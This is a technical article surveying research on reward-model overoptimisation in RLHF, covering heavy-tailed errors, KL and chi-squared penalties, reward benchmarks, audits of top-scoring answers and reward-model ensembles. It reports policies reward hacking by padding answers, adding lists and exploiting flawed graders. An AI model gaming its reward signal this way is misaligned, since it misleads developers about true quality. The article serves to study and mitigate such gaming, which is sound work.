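This is a tiny change, yet it adds at least 5 points to the average error, because 0.5% of the answers now have errors above 1,000. (The actual increase is about 10 points, since errors above 1,000 average 2,000.)

This kind of change requires less divergence from the starting point when the errors are more extreme. The table gives the divergence, in nats, for similar changes at different thresholds, for this heavy-tailed error and two light-tailed ones. Each change adds about 10 points to the average error in the heavy-tailed case and about 5 in the others.

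| Error threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Heavy-tailed, $1/t^2$ | Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 | 4.8 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 5.0 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 5.0 | 25,000 |

If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that making them even slightly common requires an enormous KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in average score from larger and rarer errors, and the KL divergence needed falls towards zero as the errors grow. This is true for a gain of any size, so a policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero.

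True quality can't rise in the same way if it is light-tailed. For example, if quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a limit proved by Aouad and colleagues shows that a policy 0.038 nats from the reference policy can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.038} \approx 0.28$ points. As the KL divergence approaches zero, so does the possible gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but true quality is no higher than under the reference policy. This part of their argument doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

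A larger $\beta$ doesn't help. The constant $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's answers. If the score is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greatest when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting $\beta$ to hit a target. At a fixed KL divergence, a policy can raise its average score by making a few exploits more extreme, which may lower its ordinary quality. Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by using a bounded or light-tailed reward.

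The paper's result for light-tailed errors is much more favourable. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise average quality to any level. Suppose quality and error follow independent bell curves with variance 1. The best penalised policy then raises the averages of both by $1/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$. Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gain in quality from 1 point to 2 and raises the KL divergence from 1 nat to 4. Half of the increase in score is still error, but quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

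### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but a chat model's output is closer to what a real reference policy would produce.

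Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed for jailbreaking chatbots. The best string it found scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged −0.33. Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write that string, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

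and would gain only $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$ points. (The paper prints a wrong sign in each calculation, but its results are correct.) If scores follow a bell curve, a policy that simply favoured high-scoring answers could gain about five standard deviations at the same distance. This exploit is therefore a very inefficient way to raise the score, unlike the heavy-tailed one.

These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart in its pure form may be uncommon. But Kwa and colleagues studied only two models, both from 2024 or earlier, and searched a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

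The assumption of independence is a bigger weakness. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they give an example of why this matters. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet an answer with an extremely high score is almost certainly a middling one that the reward model scored too high, because answers that good are far rarer. Selecting harder for high scores therefore can't push average quality above 1.

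In the three-answer example, no score is higher than 5, so the errors have no tail. Weakening the penalty still ruins the policy, because the reward model overrates the worst answer most. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a similar link between error and quality explains why Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't. They think the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

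### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what a developer can guarantee without assuming independence. They consider proxies whose correlation $r$ with true quality is positive under the reference policy, and they count optimisation as reward hacking only if it leaves true quality below the reference policy's. A policy optimised past its peak true quality is overoptimised, but it isn't reward hacking in this sense if it is still better than the reference policy.

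One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as the proxy, which is reasonable for ordinary driving. The optimised policy stops a car on the motorway's entry ramp. Traffic on the motorway then moves faster, which raises the average speed, while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

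Human drivers almost never park on an entry ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty that rises more steeply when a policy does things the reference policy rarely did. It uses the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If a policy makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, each use of that answer adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.26 nats to 0.005 but leaves the chi-squared divergence at about 25. The policy therefore can't reduce its chi-squared divergence by exploiting more extreme errors.

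The chi-squared divergence also leads to a guarantee. Measure score and quality in standard deviations under the reference policy. The score is then $r$ times quality plus a remainder whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. No policy can shift the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the remainder can account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the rise in score. Quality must account for the rest:

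$$\text{gain in quality} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation between score and quality is 0.8 and the policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1 from its starting point. If the score has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, quality has risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If the score has risen by 0.5, the lower bound on the change in quality is negative, so quality may have fallen.

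In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this guarantee weak and derive a tighter one, which raises the minimum in the first case from 0.38 to 0.46. Their method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation. In their experiments, this method consistently had better worst-case results than the original one.

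Both guarantees require a much better reward model as optimisation increases. For best-of-$n$, the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if ties are rare. If scores follow a bell curve, neither bound rules out a loss of quality unless the correlation exceeds the value in the last column.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | Gain in score (standard deviations) | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
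| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

Quality may well rise at lower correlations, and it always does when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. But correlation alone doesn't guarantee a rise, since a reward model's scores could have a correlation of 0.9 with quality and still be badly wrong for the 1% of answers it scores highest.

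To test the chi-squared penalty on a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They tried a range of penalty weights and report the best weight for each method, with five runs at each.

| Training | Median gold score | Median win rate against the reference policy | Range of win rates |
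|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | – | – |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9–53.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0–54.0% |

Each penalty prevented most of the damage, and the median results were similar. The clearest advantage of the chi-squared penalty was consistency. All five chi-squared runs beat the reference policy, while one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking and won only 12% of its comparisons. But five small runs per penalty are limited evidence, and the team chose the best weights by gold score, which a developer couldn't do. The main comparison also omits early stopping, which matched the KL penalty in Gao's experiments.

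Other theoretical work supports this. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that chi-squared penalties allow guarantees that KL penalties can't. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, caps how far a policy can inflate a score, even for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, stronger forms of the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores more closely aligned than KL did.

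### What a limit on distance can guarantee

A limit on KL divergence caps how common any kind of answer can become. The table gives the highest possible chance that a policy exploits a flaw, given how often the reference policy triggered it.

| KL limit (nats) | Flaw in 1 in 1,000 reference answers | Flaw in 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

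*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also concludes that, with automatic checkers, the penalty ensures hacking stays rare only if the reference policy seldom hacks and the KL limit is small. A limit of around 10 nats, which OpenAI reported as typical before summarisation quality began to fall, is too loose to offer much protection.

A tight limit also restricts improvement. If quality follows a bell curve, a policy that moves 0.1 nats from its starting point can't raise or lower average quality by more than 0.45 standard deviations. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained without a penalty exploited its automatic grader in up to half of its answers. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost too.

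In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a KL penalty made hacks less common. Adding a strong penalty pulled the policy back towards its original mix of correct answers and hacks, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Staying close to the reference policy helps only if training would otherwise make the policy worse.

The chi-squared guarantee applies to true quality, but to use it a developer has to know how strongly the score correlates with true quality. Human labels give only an estimate of that correlation, and the estimate will be too high if raters and the reward model both overrate flattery. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some cases the guaranteed gain can never rise above zero, even though a better policy exists. In those cases, a developer who insisted on the guarantee would have to keep the reference policy.

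For agents that act over many steps, the penalty must cover changes in the situations their actions lead to, as well as changes in the actions themselves. Penalising changes in answers is enough for a chatbot that writes a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each dose only a little, but over time it can push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in individual doses did not improve on the reference policy at any penalty strength they tried. Penalising changes in how often patients reached each glucose level and received each dose cut the measured health risk by about a third.

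## Can a reward model's weak spots be found in advance?

Developers can find some of a reward model's weak spots before they use it. Standard accuracy tests are good at identifying poor reward models, but much worse at predicting which of the better ones a policy will exploit during training. Checking the answers a reward model scores highest, or any reasons it gives for its scores, can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. No test can rule out a flaw too rare to appear in it.

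### What the benchmarks measure

The usual test is to have a reward model score answers of known quality and count how often the better answer to a prompt gets the higher score. RewardBench (2024), the most widely used collection of such tests, covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench (2024) tests whether the scores reflect subtle changes in content without being swayed by differences in style.

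Frick and colleagues (2024) designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to find out which test results predict the quality of a trained policy. According to *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), PPE's training runs used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Those runs therefore don't show how well a reward model scores the new answers a policy generates during reinforcement learning.

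*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. The table gives scores for the best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge.

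| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | An answer that rightly helps or refuses | 96.7 | 88.1 |
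| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers that are equally right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The larger choice of answers, usually four instead of two, may explain part of the drop. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

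The Ties score also depends on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. The ranking is right, but the Ties score penalises the model because the gap between the two correct answers is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer. Training on these scores would do more to make the policy say "red" instead of "green" than to stop it from saying "brown".

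To see whether the benchmark predicts results in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is a strong result, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also used only 16 answers per question, so it provides little evidence about flaws that matter only at larger $n$.

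The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict. The team used PPO to train the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

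Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on a different version of the underlying language model from the policy, often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also suffered when a reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for reinforcement learning but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using that reward model directly.

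The experiment may also hide overoptimisation. The team reports the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from its runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept improving.

A benchmark may predict results better when it tests what the developer wants from the policy. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their personalised benchmark track both best-of-$n$ and PPO results more closely than scores on earlier benchmarks do. But they judged those results by the same kind of personal criteria that the benchmark uses, which favours a close match.

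### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between the answers' scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer half the time and a good answer almost all the rest of the time. One reward model scores them 0 and 1. Another scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and uses the rest of its scale for answers that the policy almost never gives. Both rank every answer correctly. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each answer, training changes that number at a rate of

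$$\text{push on } y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. The first reward model gives the good answer a push of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The second gives it 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.505) = 0.0025, which is 100 times weaker. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would restore the push, but it would also magnify the gaps between the rare answers.

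Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that training with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can still improve a language model faster than training with a perfectly accurate one. It is enough for the inaccurate reward model to give one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

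To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several rewards on a common scale. A large reward model supplied the gold scores. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept the same ranking but had smaller gaps between the scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
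|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Early in training, one proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold reward itself did. Accuracy still mattered over longer runs, because gold scores levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

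The team also found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who relied on the dataset would have preferred the proxy in the second row to the one in the first.

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Averaging variance and accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These figures cover only a handful of rewards, including the one designed to be accurate but slow, so accuracy won't usually correlate negatively with success.

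Developers can measure the variance of a reward model's scores before training, without human labels, by scoring a sample of the policy's answers. But low variance mainly delays improvement, so it is a different problem from overoptimisation, which makes answers worse. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), divide score differences by the spread of scores among the answers to each prompt, which should offset part of the delay.

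*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that some scoring errors are harmless and a few even help. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% and bad ones 79%. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The formula above gives the mediocre answer a push of 0.28 and the best answer only 0.016. Training will favour the mediocre answer at first and may take a very long time to move on to the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push.

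Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make those answers more common. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy, but it was still a weak predictor, with a correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

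### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out a judgement before choosing between two answers. Lai and colleagues compared two of these judges, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, which is specialised for judging. The RewardBench 2 figures below come from pairs of answers instead of groups of four.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right choices with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Right choices with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
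|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a range of tests, while the test scores of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

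Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the judge's faulty reasons for its choices. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic answer because the list makes it easier to scan. The choice is right, but a policy trained by this judge could earn more reward by adding lists without becoming more sympathetic.

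To measure how common this is, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each correct choice and check whether the judge's reasons matched them. Another model might have found other reasons equally valid. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. The two judges differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't establish that faulty reasons caused the collapse.

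The team's remedy is a better test. They trained two versions of a judge with the same settings. One earned a reward for every right choice, and the other only when its reasons also matched the reference. They then used each version to train a policy that had averaged 53.9 on eight tests.

| 14-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right choices with wrong reasons | Trained policy's average |
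|---|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for right choices | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for right choices with matching reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Rewarding the judge only for right choices made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. Requiring matching reasons as well improved both its accuracy and its reasons, and led to a better policy. That policy improved mostly on chat tests, while its maths, science and programming scores fell slightly. Language models mark two of those chat tests, so some of the gain may reflect preferences they share with the judge.

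Across all the judges the team used for training, the share of choices that were right for matching reasons correlated with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. The correlation for accuracy alone was only 0.22 to 0.38. The comparison covers few judges, and one collapsed policy can strongly affect the correlation. Still, the result suggests that checking reasons can reveal differences that accuracy alone does not show.

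### A small reward model and a large one

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The smallest reward model scored 92.0% on the original RewardBench and the largest scored 95.2%.

The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The small reward model's policy also did considerably worse on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard when the scoring adjusted for length and formatting, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from style. The large reward model's policy scored about 3 points higher on a set of competition maths problems, and the two policies were within a point of each other on programming.

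The larger model did score higher on RewardBench, with 95.2% against 92.0%, which means about 40% fewer errors. But a developer could not have told from the 92.0% score that the policy would start padding its answers. The team suggests that RewardBench is too easy to distinguish between good reward models, and that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more at that level. In their experience, low-scoring reward models usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best policy.

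The small reward model also made training unstable. Averaging the training loss differently and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The limit on rewards raised the policy's ordinary Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8.

Reinforcement learning also often became unstable or collapsed when the team used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They therefore reused prompts from that data, but left out the mathematics prompts because including them had lowered competition scores by 2%. Malik and colleagues likewise found that a mismatch in prompts hurts PPO. Developers can check for this mismatch before training.

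### Auditing the top-scoring answers

Best-of-$n$ depends on the quality of the top-ranked answers, so Gui and colleagues checked those answers directly. They used PPE's public data, which has 32 answers to each prompt in five sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Programs can check whether these answers are correct. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 pairs of task set and reward model.

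For each pair, the team calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32. If half of the 32 answers are correct but only one of the top four is, the tail excess is 25% − 50% = −25 points. A negative value means the top-scoring answers are correct less often than the full set.

The tail excess was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all in programming. The table shows the $n$ at which each reward model chose correct answers most often, and how far accuracy had fallen by $n = 32$.

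| Reward model | Correct ranking of pairs | Tail excess (points) | Best $n$ | Loss at $n = 32$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of these reward models, picking an answer at random was better than choosing by score. One of the four has 340 billion parameters, so even large reward models can have this problem. The wrong programs among the top-scoring answers were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included documentation and surrounding explanation. This fits the shortcuts that reward models learn elsewhere, but the team did not test whether these features caused the high scores.

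The results also depended on which model wrote the answers. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that is safe with one policy can therefore be harmful with another, even on the same task.

The way a developer presents answers to a reward model can also create a weakness. In a separate experiment, the team used a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the Tulu 3 8B reward model was given the question and answer, the selected answers were most accurate at $n = 64$, with no clear decline up to 256. When it was given only the answer, presented as if the user had written it, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6 points at 256. There was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the answer stayed in the assistant's turn, so the missing question alone doesn't explain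 the drop.

### Does the audit help, and how far?

To test whether the audit could improve results, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pair in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the $n$ that worked best there, up to 32, and used it as a cap in the other half. Otherwise they kept $n$ at 32. They then swapped the halves.

| | Gain from the cap (points) | 95% interval | Gain from softer selection (points) |
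|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairs | 0.85 | 0.19 to 1.68 | 0.68 |
| The six pairs with a harmful top end | 9.2 | 5.2 to 13.8 | 9.2 |

Almost all of the average gain came from the six harmful pairs, and the gain was statistically reliable for four of them. The last column shows an alternative that picks answers at random but favours those with higher scores. The strength of that preference was tuned on the other half of the data. This method worked about as well as the cap, but the audit also shows developers which tasks and reward models are at risk.

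Ordinary accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as tail excess did (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing). This may be because all six harmful reward models ranked pairs little better than guessing, or worse. A measure that used only the spread of the top scores, without checking any answers, scored just 0.355.

For these reward models and values of $n$, a developer who measured accuracy on the right task would have learned most of what the audit shows. Averaging accuracy over several tasks could have hidden the problem, because none of the 13 reward models had a harmful top end outside programming.

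Neither measure can show that a larger $n$ is safe, because a flaw can be too rare to affect the results of small batches. Combining many prompts helps only a little. If one answer in 10,000 triggers a flaw, a developer with 32 answers to each of 500 prompts would expect only one or two such answers among the 16,000, too few to change an average noticeably. The developer would be more likely to find the flaw by generating far more answers and checking only the top-scoring ones, because answers that trigger the flaw rank first.

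Reinforcement learning makes advance testing even harder because the policy keeps changing. Eurus's results reversed between two ordinary language models, which suggests that a developer should repeat the audit on new answers as training proceeds. People would have to judge those answers for helpfulness, since this study's automatic checks measure only correctness.

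## Which methods reduce the drift, and by how much?

In controlled tests, several methods delay or prevent the fall in true quality under heavy optimisation. Developers can combine several reward models, choose among answers more cautiously, correct the reward model or its data, or use a different kind of grader. Most of these work best against errors that differ between scorers or occur mainly in unusual answers, and do much less about errors that every scorer shares.

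### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

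$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \lambda \times \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The worst-case rule and the variance penalty both lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. The next table shows three made-up answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | True quality | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
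|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Exploits a flaw in scorer 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 | −3.11 |
| Exploits a flaw in all three | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 | 4.22 |

Suppose the policy has produced only the first two answers. The mean selects the answer scorer 1 rates highest, because one huge error outweighs two correct scores. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty select the good answer. If the policy then produces the third answer, all three rules select it, because its scores agree and are all too high.

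The worst-case rule also requires the scorers to use the same zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. If scorers 2 and 3 each added 10, scorer 1 would always give the lowest score, and the worst-case rule would select whichever response scorer 1 rated highest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

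Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-$n$ at up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

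At the end of the range, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Part of that gain arises because the single reward models had already passed their peak, so a developer who stopped earlier with a single reward model would gain less by switching to an ensemble.

In reinforcement learning, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it over the 3,000 steps of the test, without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

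### Why ensembles miss shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same language model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five language models (pretraining is the initial training on general text) and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

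The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to score one another's choices too highly, so an ensemble of them protects less against drift than an ensemble of models with different pretraining.

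In best-of-$n$ selection of Reddit summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. With a separate language model as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but the results showed more overoptimisation from reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

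Even ensembles with different pretraining let some flaws through:

| Task | In the preference data | After reinforcement learning against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | About 8% of answers contained lists | Roughly 50% did |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones | Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post |
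| Factually consistent news summaries | No preference data, only labels for consistency | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

The list example is a particular problem for the variance penalty. Preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often in the data, yet every member of the ensemble drifted towards the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers that are hard to choose between, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement among the members is therefore weak evidence that an unusual answer is good.

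*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, optimising its average score leads to the best policy for the reward its members estimate on average. If that average is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the biased target.

In the earlier bell-curve example, with 16 answers and a variance of 1 for both quality and error, the winner's average quality is 1.25. Averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the winner's average quality to 1.61. If half of each scorer's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging five scorers raises it only to 1.40, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 1.44. With a perfect scorer, it would be 1.77.

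### Choosing less greedily

Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged but not always choose the answer it scores highest. In soft best-of-$n$, which Khalaf and colleagues study, the policy generates $n$ answers and one is sampled with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$. Every answer is equally likely when $\lambda$ is 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$ as $\lambda$ grows. For example, if two answers score 5 and 2, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 selects the higher-scoring one 82% of the time.

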